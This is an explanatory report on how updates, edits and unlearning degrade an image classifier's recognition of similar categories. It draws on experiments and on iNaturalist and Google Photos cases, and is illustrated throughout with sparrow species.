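Adding a category can also correctly move pictures out of an old one. For example, a field guide might start listing a pale island form separately after years of counting it as a Savannah Sparrow. If the test photographs keep their old labels, the new model's correct answers are scored as negative flips, as happens with mislabelled photographs. The developer therefore needs to relabel those photographs before measuring any damage.

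Most new categories don't redefine the old ones, but adding them still makes the classifier worse at recognizing the old ones. When Ricci and colleagues doubled the number of categories in CIFAR-100, error on the original half rose from 33.27% to 40.40%. They attribute this to the crowding described earlier and to features becoming more generic as the network has to handle more categories.

Geometric crowding probably explains little of the CIFAR-100 result. The network, ResNet-18, normally produces 512 features, which leaves room to spread 50 or 100 category vectors evenly. The cosine between any two vectors would be −0.020 with 50 categories and −0.010 with 100, so they would be nearly at right angles in both cases. The additional possible wrong answers and the change in features are more likely causes. Removing the new categories from the list of possible answers would help separate these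 two causes. Any errors that disappear came from direct competition with a new category, while those that remain came from changes among the old ones.

### Learning the feeder along with the bird

If every new Song Sparrow photograph comes from one garden feeder, the network can reduce its loss by raising the Song Sparrow logit whenever it detects the feeder. It then classifies Savannah Sparrows at that feeder as Song Sparrows, and it might do the same with wrens. A cue like this, which predicts the label in training but not elsewhere, is called a *shortcut*.

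*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, which a classifier can use as a shortcut for recognising cartons. When the researchers laid a similar watermark over every test picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. It classified a watermarked pencil sharpener as a carton. Several versions of CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures or more, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

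When a classifier relies on a shortcut such as the background, its errors follow that cue rather than the resemblance between categories. A developer can test for this by pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds and checking whether the answer changes. Similar species often share a habitat, so damage from a shortcut is easy to mistake for damage from shared features.

Removing a shortcut can also do harm. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and a city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these cues matched the vehicle in 95% of training pictures. They then tried to remove one or both shortcuts with SUBG, a method that resamples the training data. The table gives percentage accuracy, calculated from the gaps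 in the paper. "Usual mix" means the proportions found in training, and "unusual" means the cue contradicts the vehicle.

| Training data | Usual mix | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

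Balancing by object made the network robust to unusual objects but cut its accuracy on unusual backgrounds by almost 50 points. Balancing by both cues narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy on the usual mix to 71.1%. The rarest combination made up 0.25% of the original training data.

Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut strengthens the network's reliance on the other. Alavi proposes instead that the network relies on the second shortcut as much as before, but no longer has evidence from the first to offset it. In his simplified model, a cue that matches the label 95% of the time contributes log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 logits, for or against the right answer. If the vehicle itself contributes 2.0, an image with a misleading background and an object that favours the right answer totals 2.0 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.0, and the network classifies it correctly. After the network is trained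 to ignore objects, the total falls to 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9, and it misclassifies the same image.

The UrbanCars figures mostly fit Alavi's account. After balancing by object, accuracy on unusual backgrounds is about the same whether the object helps or misleads (32.9% and 30.7%), as expected if the network ignores objects. The account also predicts accuracy between the original 82.3% and 28.4%. Both results are near the bottom of that range, though, so the network may also have come to rely more on backgrounds.

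Alavi tested the idea on a network trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using CUB-200-2011 birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The background was one shortcut and a watermark was the other. Training the network to ignore backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds with misleading watermarks from 97.3% to 93.5%, and training it to ignore watermarks lowered accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds from 91.9% to 86.2%. A CLIP vision transformer changed in the predicted directions on average. The paper has a single author, who used AI tools to help develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

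The same experiments show how wrong labels and shortcuts can reinforce each other. Alavi trained the network to ignore backgrounds but left the watermark as a usable cue, then replaced the bird in 5% of the training pictures with one of the other type and kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst-affected combination of cues fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. On pictures with a swapped bird, the network's prediction matched the bird only 18% of the time, down from 90%. His original formula predicted that the network would withstand up to 10% of such errors. Because one of the two types made up only 21% of the data, the formula matched the results only after he added the correction for unequal proportions.

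The test used two broad groups of birds rather than similar species, but a patch can combine the same problems. If some of the feeder photographs labelled Song Sparrow actually show Savannah Sparrows, the feeder still predicts the label in those pictures but the plumage does not. The network is then more likely to rely on the feeder.

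## Can one category be corrected without touching the rest?

A developer can change a few weights directly, or retrain the classifier and then undo part of the change. Several such methods correct their target and barely change average accuracy elsewhere. Few of their tests measure accuracy on similar categories separately. Most of those that do are from experiments on removing a category, where the most similar categories usually lose accuracy.

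### What a locality score can hide

Researchers who edit classifiers often report two scores. As Liu and Doughty (2026), in *Let's Split Up*, define them, *generality* is accuracy on new examples of the edited categories, and *locality* covers everything else:

locality = correct predictions on non-target examples after the edit / correct predictions before it

A locality of 100% means that the edit caused no net loss of accuracy elsewhere. Because the ratio compares accuracies, corrected mistakes can offset new ones.

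Suppose an edit to a 200-species classifier lowers accuracy on one neighbour by 40 points and does not affect the other 198 non-target species. With equal numbers of test photographs per species, average accuracy over the 199 non-target species falls by 40/199, or 0.2 points. If that average was 80% before the edit, locality is 99.7%. An edit that lowers accuracy on every non-target species by 0.2 points gets the same score. Even at 99% locality, four neighbours could have lost 40 points each.

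### Correcting a mistake about the scene

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed how a network treats a concept that appears in pictures of many categories. Their ImageNet classifier, an older design called VGG16, often failed on vehicles in snow. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with snow texture, and recorded the features at that spot before and after a chosen layer. They then changed the layer so that the features of a snowy road going in produced those of an ordinary road coming out. The change has the form

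new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹d)ᵀ

where W is the layer's weight matrix, d is the main direction of the snowy road's input features, and C summarises the input features of other pictures. The method searches for the list of numbers Λ that best produces the desired output. If the layer is linear, the output for another picture with input features k changes by

change in output = Λ × (d · C⁻¹k)

C⁻¹ shrinks the change along directions that are common in other pictures. Suppose d combines a common feature and a rare one equally, and the common one is ten times as strong in C. A picture with only the common feature then changes a tenth as much as a picture with only the rare one. This protects most pictures, but gives less protection to a look-alike that shares the rare feature.

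The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but fine-tuning on the same single picture did not. To check for side effects, the researchers measured accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. It fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. These images are a good test because the edit is most likely to harm them, but the result pools all their categories. ImageNet has 50 test images per category, so if all three showed skis, accuracy on that category would have fallen by 6 points.

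They also fixed a weakness in CLIP, which labelled household objects as iPods if someone attached a piece of paper to them with "iPod" written on it. Again using one picture, they made the network treat the written word as a blank area, which corrected all of these errors in their test. Fine-tuning corrected many of them too, but it could make the network associate the word with the training picture's category, or lower accuracy on real iPods.

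*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) offers possible evidence that a classifier can be corrected on some categories without harming the rest. People searched a large web collection for kinds of pictures that ViT-H/14, a very large vision transformer, got wrong, such as bananas on kitchen counters. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 20 pictures from each of 30 such groups, which covered six ImageNet categories. Accuracy on new pictures from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

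They also tested 19 control groups with other labels. They included microwaves in kitchens because the network had labelled bananas on counters as microwaves, and consommé because it had given that label to lemons next to tea. Another control showed witches with cauldrons, as a counterpart to pictures of witches on brooms. Average accuracy on the controls rose slightly, from 91.3% to 91.9%.

The network confused these controls with the targets, but the named examples, such as a banana and a microwave, do not look alike. The network had apparently relied on the kitchen counter, so it could correct the mistake by relying on the counter less. A network that confuses two sparrow species usually has no such irrelevant cue to drop. The result is therefore good evidence that a patch can correct a shortcut without harming recognition of the category the shortcut led to, but weak evidence about similar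 species.

The controls' average is more informative because there were only 19 of them. If one had lost 40 points, the other 18 would have had to gain almost 3 points each to produce the reported rise. The paper cautions that it tested only one round of fine-tuning on a few labels, and that smaller networks may forget more.

### Blending the old and new weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) fine-tunes CLIP on a task it does badly, then mixes the original and fine-tuned weights. In one series with a large version of CLIP, raising the fine-tuned share from 5% to 45% increased accuracy on the patched task from 79.9% to 91.0%, while accuracy on other tasks fell from 93.1% to 92.7%. Near the fine-tuned end of the range, accuracy was 92.8% on the patched task and 91.5% on the others, so the second half of the range improved the patched task only slightly and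 caused most of the loss on other tasks.

Blending can sometimes keep a correction and save a neighbour. Suppose an update changes only the last layer. On a Song Sparrow photograph, the correct logit trailed by 0.6 before the update and leads by 0.4 after it. On a Savannah Sparrow photograph, the correct logit led by 0.4 and now trails by 0.1. With a share α of the old weights, the two leads are

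Song Sparrow: 0.4 − α

Savannah Sparrow: 0.5α − 0.1

Any α between 0.2 and 0.4 classifies both photographs correctly. If the update had left the Savannah Sparrow trailing by 0.4 instead, its photograph would need an α above 0.5, and no blend would classify both correctly. So blending helps most when the update has overshot, and it can't separate two species whose photographs need opposite changes.

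The large CLIP results provide little evidence about that conflict. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) notes that the earlier work measured forgetting as lost accuracy on tasks. When users test CLIP on a task, they normally give it only that task's category names, so it can't mistake a picture for a similar patched category from another task. On Office-Home, where fine-tuned categories did compete with categories absent from fine-tuning, Tu and colleagues recovered little of the lost accuracy by blending.

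Schumann and colleagues instead counted negative flips in classifiers of short texts and news articles. They trained the old model further on the old and new data together, then blended the resulting weights with the original ones. This cut negative flips by up to a factor of three, and in all but one experiment some blend reduced them without losing the new model's accuracy. Like focal distillation, the method pulls the new model towards the old one, but it doesn't change the training procedure.

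One of their variants keeps more of the weights that mattered most to the old model:

blended weight = [αF × old + (1 − α) × new] / [αF + (1 − α)]

F measures how strongly a weight affected the old model's predictions. With α = 0.5, a weight with F = 3 becomes 75% old value and 25% new value, and a weight with F = 0 takes its new value entirely. The results may not apply to an update trained only on photographs of one species, because the updates tested always included the old training data. The flip counts also cover the whole test set and don't separate out similar categories.

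### Changing only the last layer

Adding weight vectors for new categories can make a classifier assign images from old categories to the new ones, even if nothing else in the network changes. Liu and Doughty measured this effect in a video classifier when they split one category into finer ones, such as dividing "pushing" by direction. If the classifier already separates throwing left to right from throwing right to left, subtracting the average vector for throwing from each of those weight vectors gives a *modifier* for each direction. Adding each modifier to the vector for pushing produces a vector for the matching subcategory without any training videos.

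On the first half of their benchmark of everyday actions, this gave a generality of 46.3% and a locality of 98.9%. On the two halves of the gymnastics videos, generality was 34.2% and 18.9%, with locality near 98%. A baseline that used CLIP to choose among the subcategories reached a generality of 27.6% on the first half of the everyday actions. Its locality was perfect because it left the classifier unchanged.

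The small loss occurs because several new logits replace one old logit. Suppose a bird classifier gives a photograph of a Song Sparrow a logit of 5.0 for Song Sparrow and 4.6 for Savannah Sparrow. The developer then splits Savannah Sparrow into a pale and a dark form, whose modifiers change the logit by +0.6 and −0.6. The pale form's logit is now 5.2, so the classifier mislabels the photograph as a pale Savannah Sparrow. More subcategories create more chances for this error, which may be why locality fell slightly as their number grew.

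The first set had 118 categories besides the one being split. If all of them contributed equally to the correct predictions, complete failure on one would lower locality only to 99.2%. The reported 98.9% is an average over many splits, and Liu and Doughty don't give locality for the most similar categories, so one of those could still have been badly damaged.

They also fine-tuned the classifier on videos of the new subcategories alone. The table gives percentages.

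| Weights that training could change | Training videos | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | One per subcategory | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| Whole last layer | One per subcategory | 50.7 | 96.4 |
| New vectors only | One per subcategory | 48.4 | 98.4 |
| New vectors only, starting from the modifiers | One per subcategory | 52.8 | 98.2 |
| Whole last layer | All available | 86.7 | 22.1 |
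| New vectors only | All available | 86.7 | 19.2 |

In the last row, the features and the other categories' weight vectors stayed fixed, yet the classifier lost about 80% of its correct predictions on those categories. Liu and Doughty attribute this to a strong bias towards the new categories. This is the same competition between categories that Mai and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning, but here nothing else can explain the loss. Freezing the rest of a network doesn't protect the other categories if training can keep raising the target's logit.

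Language models can now make such edits. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, tools to inspect a classifier and change its weights. Each language model was given five or eight example pictures with the desired labels and 64 reference pictures on which the classifier's predictions should not change. It saw only the classifier's responses to these pictures, not the pictures themselves. It could make at most eight edits and had no access to training.

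Opus usually added a list of numbers to the desired category's weight vector and subtracted the same list from the current category's. Like a training step on the last layer, such an edit is most likely to harm the recognition of pictures with similar features.

The table shows Opus's results on networks with ordinary training. The bird task used the landbird and waterbird classifier described earlier and moved one species to the other group. For that task, "side effect" means the share of pictures of other species whose prediction changed. For the other tasks, it means the share of previously correct predictions outside the target that became wrong. The last column gives the change in overall accuracy in percentage points.

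| Edit | Success | Side effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species, ResNet-18 | 51% | 10.1% | −5.1 |
| Move a bird species, vision transformer | 39% | 5.9% | −3.8 |
| Fix a confusion between two of 20 CIFAR-100 groups, ResNet-18 | 61% | 1.4% | −0.8 |
| Fix the same kind of confusion, vision transformer | 62% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| Fix misclassified sketches of one category, ResNet-18 | 78% | 5.7% | −3.4 |

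Across all tasks, accuracy ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited network. Opus's first edit typically lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and later edits recovered much of that. Ropinski and Kranz also rehearsed edits during training to make networks easier to edit. For bird species in the vision transformer, this raised Opus's success from 39% to 85%, but it also raised the side effect from 5.9% to 8.5%.

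The paper doesn't separate similar categories from the rest. When an edit stops the classifier from labelling group A as group B, pictures of B are the most obviously at risk. If the 19 groups besides A contributed equally to the correct predictions and all of a 1.4% side effect fell on B, B would lose about 27% of its correct answers. The bird task is the closest of these experiments to a one-species patch, and counting its changed predictions by species would show whether the most similar species were affected most.

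### Removing a category altogether

*Class unlearning* makes a classifier stop recognising one category, often for privacy or security. The simplest way to stop it from naming a category is to delete the label from the possible answers, as Google did in Google Photos. Deleting a label can't make the classifier worse at recognising a similar category. If Savannah Sparrow had the highest logit before Song Sparrow was deleted, it still does, and some Savannah Sparrows previously labelled Song Sparrow are now labelled correctly.

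If unlearning lowers a neighbour's accuracy, the method must have changed the features or the remaining logits. These unlearning experiments isolate that kind of damage. A patch can cause the same damage, but it also raises the target's logit.

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, claim that one category can be changed almost independently of the rest. Their *class vector* is the difference between a category's average features after and before fine-tuning:

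class vector = average features after fine-tuning − average features before

To remove a category, the method subtracts 1.5 times its class vector from a picture's features, but only if the cosine between those features and the category's average is above 0.5. An alternative version trains a small part of the network to produce the same shift permanently.

With a vision transformer, the first version reduced accuracy on the removed category to zero for handwritten digits, satellite images and traffic signs, and lowered average accuracy on the other categories by at most 0.6 points. It worked less well on textures, where accuracy on the removed category fell from 73.5% to 13.5% and average accuracy on the others fell from 82.3% to 78.1%. The permanent version lowered that average to 72.9%. With a ResNet-50 on digits, average accuracy on the other digits was only 84.2%, compared with 99.4%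 when a random vector replaced the class vector.

Kim and Do's argument for independence relies on *neural collapse*, a pattern near the end of training in which each category's features gather around their average and the averages spread out evenly. They report evidence that vision transformers approximately meet these conditions. But perfectly even averages are all equally far apart, so a Savannah Sparrow is no closer to a Song Sparrow than a pelican is. The proof therefore assumes no near neighbours. In a network that has them, a Savannah Sparrow whose features have a cosine of 0.7 with the Song Sparrow average would also pass the threshold and receive the shift.

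Kim and Do also used class vectors to subtract snow from pictures of seven categories, which raised accuracy from 55.2% to between 69.7% and 72.7% with the same kind of network. They measured this accuracy only on the snowy pictures, and they reported their unlearning results as an average over the remaining categories.

Other unlearning papers do report accuracy on similar categories separately. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), removing "willow tree" from a CIFAR-100 classifier lowered accuracy on "maple tree" from 73% to 47%, the largest loss of any remaining category. That loss lowers the average over the 99 remaining categories by 0.26 points. The classifier most often relabelled willows as palm trees, forests and oaks, so a developer who monitored only those categories could have missed the drop in accuracy on maples. In a separate test, removing "automobile" led the classifier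 to label many cars as trucks but did not lower accuracy on the remaining categories.

*Deep Unlearning* (2023) removed the Tibetan Terrier from an ImageNet classifier whose categories included 118 dog breeds. Accuracy then fell on the five categories most often confused with the terrier. The paper also suggests that removing cats from a smaller classifier may have erased features needed to recognise dogs.

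*Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) compares similar and dissimilar categories most directly. It measured similarity with features from DINOv2, a separate network, so the measure did not depend on the classifier being edited. Accuracy on "lion" dropped 75% when the classifier unlearned "tiger", and accuracy on "pliers" dropped 46% when it unlearned "scissors". In both cases, the category closest to the unlearned one was the worst affected.

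For tiger sketches, the median drop was 28% among the more similar categories and 11% among the rest. Over the 25 remaining categories, the correlation between similarity and loss was 0.76, though the nearest neighbour accounted for most of it. The pattern was partly due to the method, which has a setting that directs the forgetting towards similar categories. Turning that setting off lowered the correlation to 0.63. Updating only the output layers lowered it to 0.52, which suggests that changes to the features contributed to the damage.

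In one clear counterexample, *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) removed categories such as "basketball", "revolver" and "school bus" from CLIP by changing a single layer. It then tested related categories and the five that the network scored highest, and accuracy on both sets was about as high as on ImageNet as a whole. This rules out a collapse like the lion's, but a smaller loss is still possible, because a related category could have started well above the ImageNet average and fallen to it.

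A test on similar pictures doesn't always cover similar categories. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) removes random pictures from all ten CIFAR-10 categories, then builds a "retain-similar" test set by matching each removed picture with the most similar remaining picture of the same category. An equivalent test for a Song Sparrow patch would use other pictures of Song Sparrows and none of Savannah Sparrows.

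## What has been seen in deployed systems?

Evidence from classifiers in public use is weaker than experimental evidence, because developers rarely publish accuracy for each category before and after an update. The best-documented case is iNaturalist, whose website and apps suggest a species when someone uploads a photograph. Its staff release a new version of the classifier every month or two and publish its average accuracy. Users complain on the forum when the classifier starts misidentifying a species they know, and in a few cases someone has found the cause.

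### A new classifier every month or two

Until 2022, iNaturalist's staff retrained the whole network for each release. In August of that year they announced a faster method, which trained only the last layer and froze the rest of the network, including the part that extracts features (iNaturalist, 2022). The training data covered more than 60,000 taxa, mostly species but also some genera and families. Staff said the new model might be slightly less accurate than a fully retrained one, though it did nearly as well as the previous model in their tests.

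iNaturalist planned to retrain the whole network about once a year to give its quick monthly releases a new base. The first base took about four months to train, according to iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model v2.1 including 1,770 new taxa*, and six consecutive monthly releases started from it. Because none of them started from the previous release, a bias that training introduced into the last layer one month did not pass to the next month's release through the weights.

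iNaturalist includes a species in its computer vision suggestions once it has at least 100 photographs from 60 observations, according to *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* (2024) gives a limit of 1,000 training photographs per taxon. The western honey bee has more than 400,000 observations, so staff draw a different small fraction of them each month. With this limit, the most photographed species have roughly ten times as many training photographs as the least photographed, compared with 435 times in the 2017 research dataset from the same site.

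Version 2.27, announced in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (loarie, 2026), came out on 7 January 2026 with 112,613 taxa, 1,178 more than the previous version. Another release on 20 May added over 1,300 taxa, according to iNaturalist's updates for May 2026. Its updates for July 2026 report a further release and mention a version 2.30.

These releases differ from an update for one sparrow species because each trains on every taxon in the model. They are closer to Yan and colleagues' experiments that added categories, which broke more correct predictions than the other updates in that study. A release can also remove taxa. When version 1.2 replaced version 1.1 in September 2022, iNaturalist (2022) counted 1,165 taxa that were in the old model but not the new one. Most had been renamed or replaced by something more specific, as when a species of curassow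 replaced its genus. But 31 were dropped for lack of data, including the encrusting rose sponge, after users decided that many of its photographs showed something else. The classifier can no longer name those 31 taxa, regardless of how its features changed.

### What the release check can detect

In March 2024, iNaturalist staff measured how much the choice of training photographs affects accuracy. They trained an alternate version 2.11 of their classifier on the same taxa as the original but with a different sample of photographs. They then tested both versions on 1,000 observations from each of several broad groups and regions. Average accuracy differed by less than about 2 percentage points, so iNaturalist advises being suspicious of any new training method that improves accuracy by less than that.

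This is a useful baseline, and few developers publish one. But it covers only averages, which can hide many flips. Yan and colleagues, for example, measured a negative flip rate (NFR) of 7.77% on an iNaturalist dataset. The two versions of 2.11 also seem to have shared a base network, so the comparison doesn't cover the effects of changing the base.

Staff now run a similar check before each release. They draw 1,000 random observations per broad group from photographs not used in training, and compare the old and new models' answers with the species the community agreed on. The table gives average accuracy from three of these checks, which loarie reported in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa* (2024), *Over 3,000 species added to the computer vision model v2.15* (2024) and *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (2024).

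| Release | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 88.1% (v2.12) | 88.2% (v2.13) |
| August 2024 | 87.9% (v2.14) | 88.8% (v2.15) |
| October 2024 | 90.6% (v2.15) | 90.7% (v2.16) |

Version 2.15 appears twice, with 88.8% in August and 90.6% in October. This 1.8-point difference between two checks of the same version is larger than any difference between neighbouring versions. Only the two figures within a row can be compared, so the published numbers can't show a slow decline over many releases. loarie agreed that testing every model on the same photographs would have advantages, but said keeping such a set aside is complicated on a site whose data and taxonomy keep changing.

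The check has little chance of detecting the loss of a single species. If a group contains 10,000 equally common species, a sample of 1,000 observations has a 90% chance of including no photographs of a given species, in which case the classifier could stop recognising it without the score changing. Common species do appear in the sample, but each has little effect on the score. A species that supplies 0.5% of its group's observations will have about five photographs in the sample, and a fall from 90% to zero on that species lowers the group's score by 0.45 points. Even if the classifier stopped recognising a species completely, the score would fall by 2 points only if that species supplied more than 2% of the group's observations.

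The choice of test photographs probably also hides some damage. They all come from Research Grade observations, which generally means users have agreed on the species. Photographs of look-alikes that people can't tell apart seldom reach that grade, so the hardest confusions are likely to be underrepresented. A user in the forum thread *New Computer Vision Model Released* also said that newcomers often accept the classifier's suggestion and then agree with the first experienced person who corrects it. One expert then effectively decides the label. If that expert agrees with a wrong suggestion instead of correcting it, the test will score the classifier's error as correct.

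Staff do have data that could answer the question. In the same thread, one of them checked the results for two moths, *Noctua pronuba* and *Peridroma saucia*, because a user had often seen the first misidentified as the second. The newest model was more than 90% accurate on both and never confused them in the test set. The staff member cautioned against drawing strong conclusions, since the test set held at most 100 observations per taxon. The result is still more informative about these two moths than any average, and it suggests that people, rather than the current classifier, may have made many of the mistakes the user had seen.

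### False suggestions and lost recognition

Most complaints on the forum are about a species that the classifier suggests too often, which can happen without any loss of recognition elsewhere. When version 2.16 came out with 94,758 taxa, one user noted that people had observed about 490,000 species on the site. The classifier cannot correctly identify a species that is not in the model, so any species it suggests for such a photograph will be wrong. A false suggestion is evidence of a class-level regression only if the photograph shows a species that an earlier version recognised.

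The best-known of these complaints is the 2025 thread *Computer vision suggested IDs getting worse for a spider species*. The person who started it runs a project on *Enoplognatha ovata*, a small, widespread spider with more than 5,000 Research Grade identifications. Earlier mistakes had mostly involved spiders with very similar colouring, but over the previous month the poster had seen more photographs wrongly given this name, including some that did not show spiders. The poster wondered whether the classifier was suggesting the name more often because the species had become so common on the site.

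The limit on training photographs makes that explanation doubtful. A species with over 5,000 identifications will have reached the limit of 1,000 photographs long before, so further observations change which photographs the staff draw, not how many. The species has up to ten times as many training photographs as a newly added spider, and in the calculation for a changed mix of photographs, a tenfold difference gave an advantage of 2.3 logits. But that advantage would have existed for many releases, so it can't explain a change within a month.

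Other users offered different explanations. One suggested that the species' photographs had become more varied in light, angle and background, and therefore more like those of other species. This could happen even with the limit, because a random sample from a more varied collection is also more varied. Another pointed to the City Nature Challenge, an annual event that brings in many new users, some of whom accept whatever the classifier suggests.

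An influx of newcomers could produce this pattern with no change in the classifier. Suppose people upload 1,000 photographs of other spiders in a month, the classifier wrongly suggests *E. ovata* for 2% of them, and half the users accept the suggestion. That makes 10 wrong identifications. If uploads triple during the event and 90% of users accept, the same 2% error rate produces 54. The second user suggested checking whether the mistakes declined the following month. Nobody in the thread reported the result or compared the old and new models on the same photographs.

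A classifier can wrongly suggest the same species for years. An orchid identifier, commenting on the March 2024 experiment, said that the classifier often named *Spathoglottis plicata* for orchids with quite different flowers. *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works* (2026) describes a long-running tendency to label almost any plain brown moth pupa in western North America as the moth *Dargida procinctus*. A problem that persists through many releases isn't a regression caused by any one of them.

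A user comment on version 2.13 is closer to the damage this report is about. The user wrote that since its release, many more hard clams (*Mercenaria mercenaria*) on the Atlantic coast of the United States were being identified as another clam, *Rangia cuneata*. If the classifier used to get those photographs right, it has become worse at recognizing hard clams because it wrongly suggests *Rangia cuneata*. The published average rose by 0.1 points in the same release. The user named两 species, a region and a starting date, which is enough to design a test, but the replies gave no figures for either clam.

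Adding a similar species can also make a classifier worse at recognizing one that it used to name by default. A user in the thread *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so* described this pattern in plants. At first the model has been trained on only the most common species in a group, so it names that species even for a poor photograph and is usually right. Once it has been trained on a dozen species in the group, a poor photograph doesn't show enough detail to distinguish them.

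Some of the accuracy lost this way never reflected an ability to tell the species apart. Suppose 90% of the photographs in a group show species A, and the old model labels every photograph in the group as A. It scores 100% on A and 90% on the group. After the update, the new model scores 95% on A and 70% on the others, or 92.5% on the group. This is a class-level regression for species A, and people who photograph it will notice, although the classifier has become more useful overall.

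Users report improvements too. One had corrected the names on photographs of a taxon that, before the model included it, people almost always misidentified as another species. After staff added the taxon, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly in a few spot checks. Another user wrote in *New Computer Vision Model Released* that they saw fewer mistakes among beardtongues, a group of wildflowers, though possibly because observers had become more careful. People have more reason to post about a failure than about a species the model still identifies correctly, so the number of complaints is poor evidence of how common regressions are.

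### Causes outside the network

The suggestions users see also depend on the location, the list of species names and the software that prepares the picture, so a fault in any of these can look like damage from retraining.

Sometimes the release date rules out a new model as the cause of errors. In a comment on the August 2022 announcement, a user reported recent trouble with suggestions and linked to a forum discussion of similar errors. A staff member replied that the new model had gone live only a few hours before the announcement, so it could not have affected the observations in that discussion. But even errors that begin after a release could have another cause.

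A location filter can make an image classifier seem to have lost a species it still recognises. iNaturalist combines its classifier with a second model that estimates where each taxon lives, which improves accuracy by as much as 20% in some groups. In 2024 a user reported in *CV Has Stopped Recognizing Eastern Grey Squirrels In Introduced Range* that the site no longer suggested eastern grey squirrels in south-western British Columbia, where they are common, and offered native squirrels instead. A reply in the thread showed that the eastern grey squirrel was still the best visual match, but the location model had put it just below the threshold for species expected nearby. Turning off that filter brought the suggestion back.

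A taxonomic change explains part of the 2025–26 bird thread. One user saw that many photos of collared araçaris, small toucans, from Costa Rica and Panama were identified as *Pteroglossus erythropygius*, which lives much further south. iNaturalist used to treat the two birds as one species, but taxonomists had recently split them. Another user explained that staff had exported the training data before the split, so the model had a single output for both birds. This mistake could therefore appear without any change to the network's weights. The model could not tell the birds apart until a later release was trained on them as separate species.

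People may also be using different versions on the same day. According to iNaturalist's updates for January 2026, version 2.27 reached the website that month, when the app had only just moved its built-in model from version 2.17 to 2.20. In July the app moved to 2.30, so someone who relies on its live suggestions gets the changes from several releases at once.

The clearest cases involve how the software prepares the picture. The classifier needs a square image, and for a long time the software squeezed rectangular photographs to fit, which could make a narrow leaf look wide. Shortly before version 2.12, staff switched to cropping out the centre, and average accuracy rose by 2.1%. Users then began to report bizarre suggestions. In *iNat AI bizarre misidentifications/suggestions*, a staff member traced them to the new cropping combined with an old fault in the iPhone app, which resized very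 small pictures oddly but had done little harm before. Average accuracy had improved while recognition of one kind of picture got much worse, as can happen after a patch, but the affected pictures had their size in common rather than their species. Because the new cropping arrived with a new model, users could reasonably suspect the retraining.

In an earlier thread, *Did something change with the AI?*, a user reported that the site no longer suggested "mallard" for an old photograph of mallards. Others found similar failures with wrens, ospreys and a harvestman, and users first blamed a recent change to the location filter. The user then uploaded the same mallard photograph again and got good suggestions on the upload page, but poor ones on the finished observation's page. Judging by the site's public code, the photographs had moved to a new web address, and the observation page was now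 sending the classifier a tiny cropped copy. When the user uploaded that tiny copy, the upload page gave poor suggestions too. The model was the same for both uploads, so this was convincing evidence that the image was the cause. Staff confirmed it and applied the same fix to every affected observation.

The best individual example in the bird thread has not been tested in this way. The site correctly identified a user's old, very poor photograph of a short-toed snake eagle, but a couple of months later it suggested the wrong species for the same picture. That is a negative flip, or close to one. But the location model had also changed during 2025, and ordinary retraining flips some photographs anyway. To separate these causes, staff would have to run both image models without the location filter on the saved picture, and then on many other photographs of snake eagles. Another user pointed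 out that published accuracy for birds had risen from 77–86% for the June version to 78–90% for the November one. Those figures are evidence against a general decline in bird recognition, but they can't show whether recognition of this eagle got worse.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the program from using the label. Tom Simonite later tested the program on 40,000 images, including many of animals, for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (*Wired*, 2018). Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. The program could still find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, as well as capuchin monkeys if the search left out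 the word "monkey".

This is strong evidence of a deliberate block. Damage from training would have depended on the animals' appearance, not on whether a search for the same capuchins contained one particular word. The photographs of gorillas became impossible to find because the company had removed the label, not because correcting how the classifier labelled people had shifted gorillas into another category.

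The block still affected similar categories, perhaps because a deleted label's pictures pass to the category with the next highest logit. If the program gave a photograph of a person a logit of 5.0 for gorilla, 4.7 for chimpanzee and 4.5 for person, removing only the gorilla label would have changed the result to chimpanzee, which is equally offensive. Google would have had to block the chimpanzee label too for the program to choose "person". Each extra blocked label makes the mistake less likely but increases the number of animals that users can't find.

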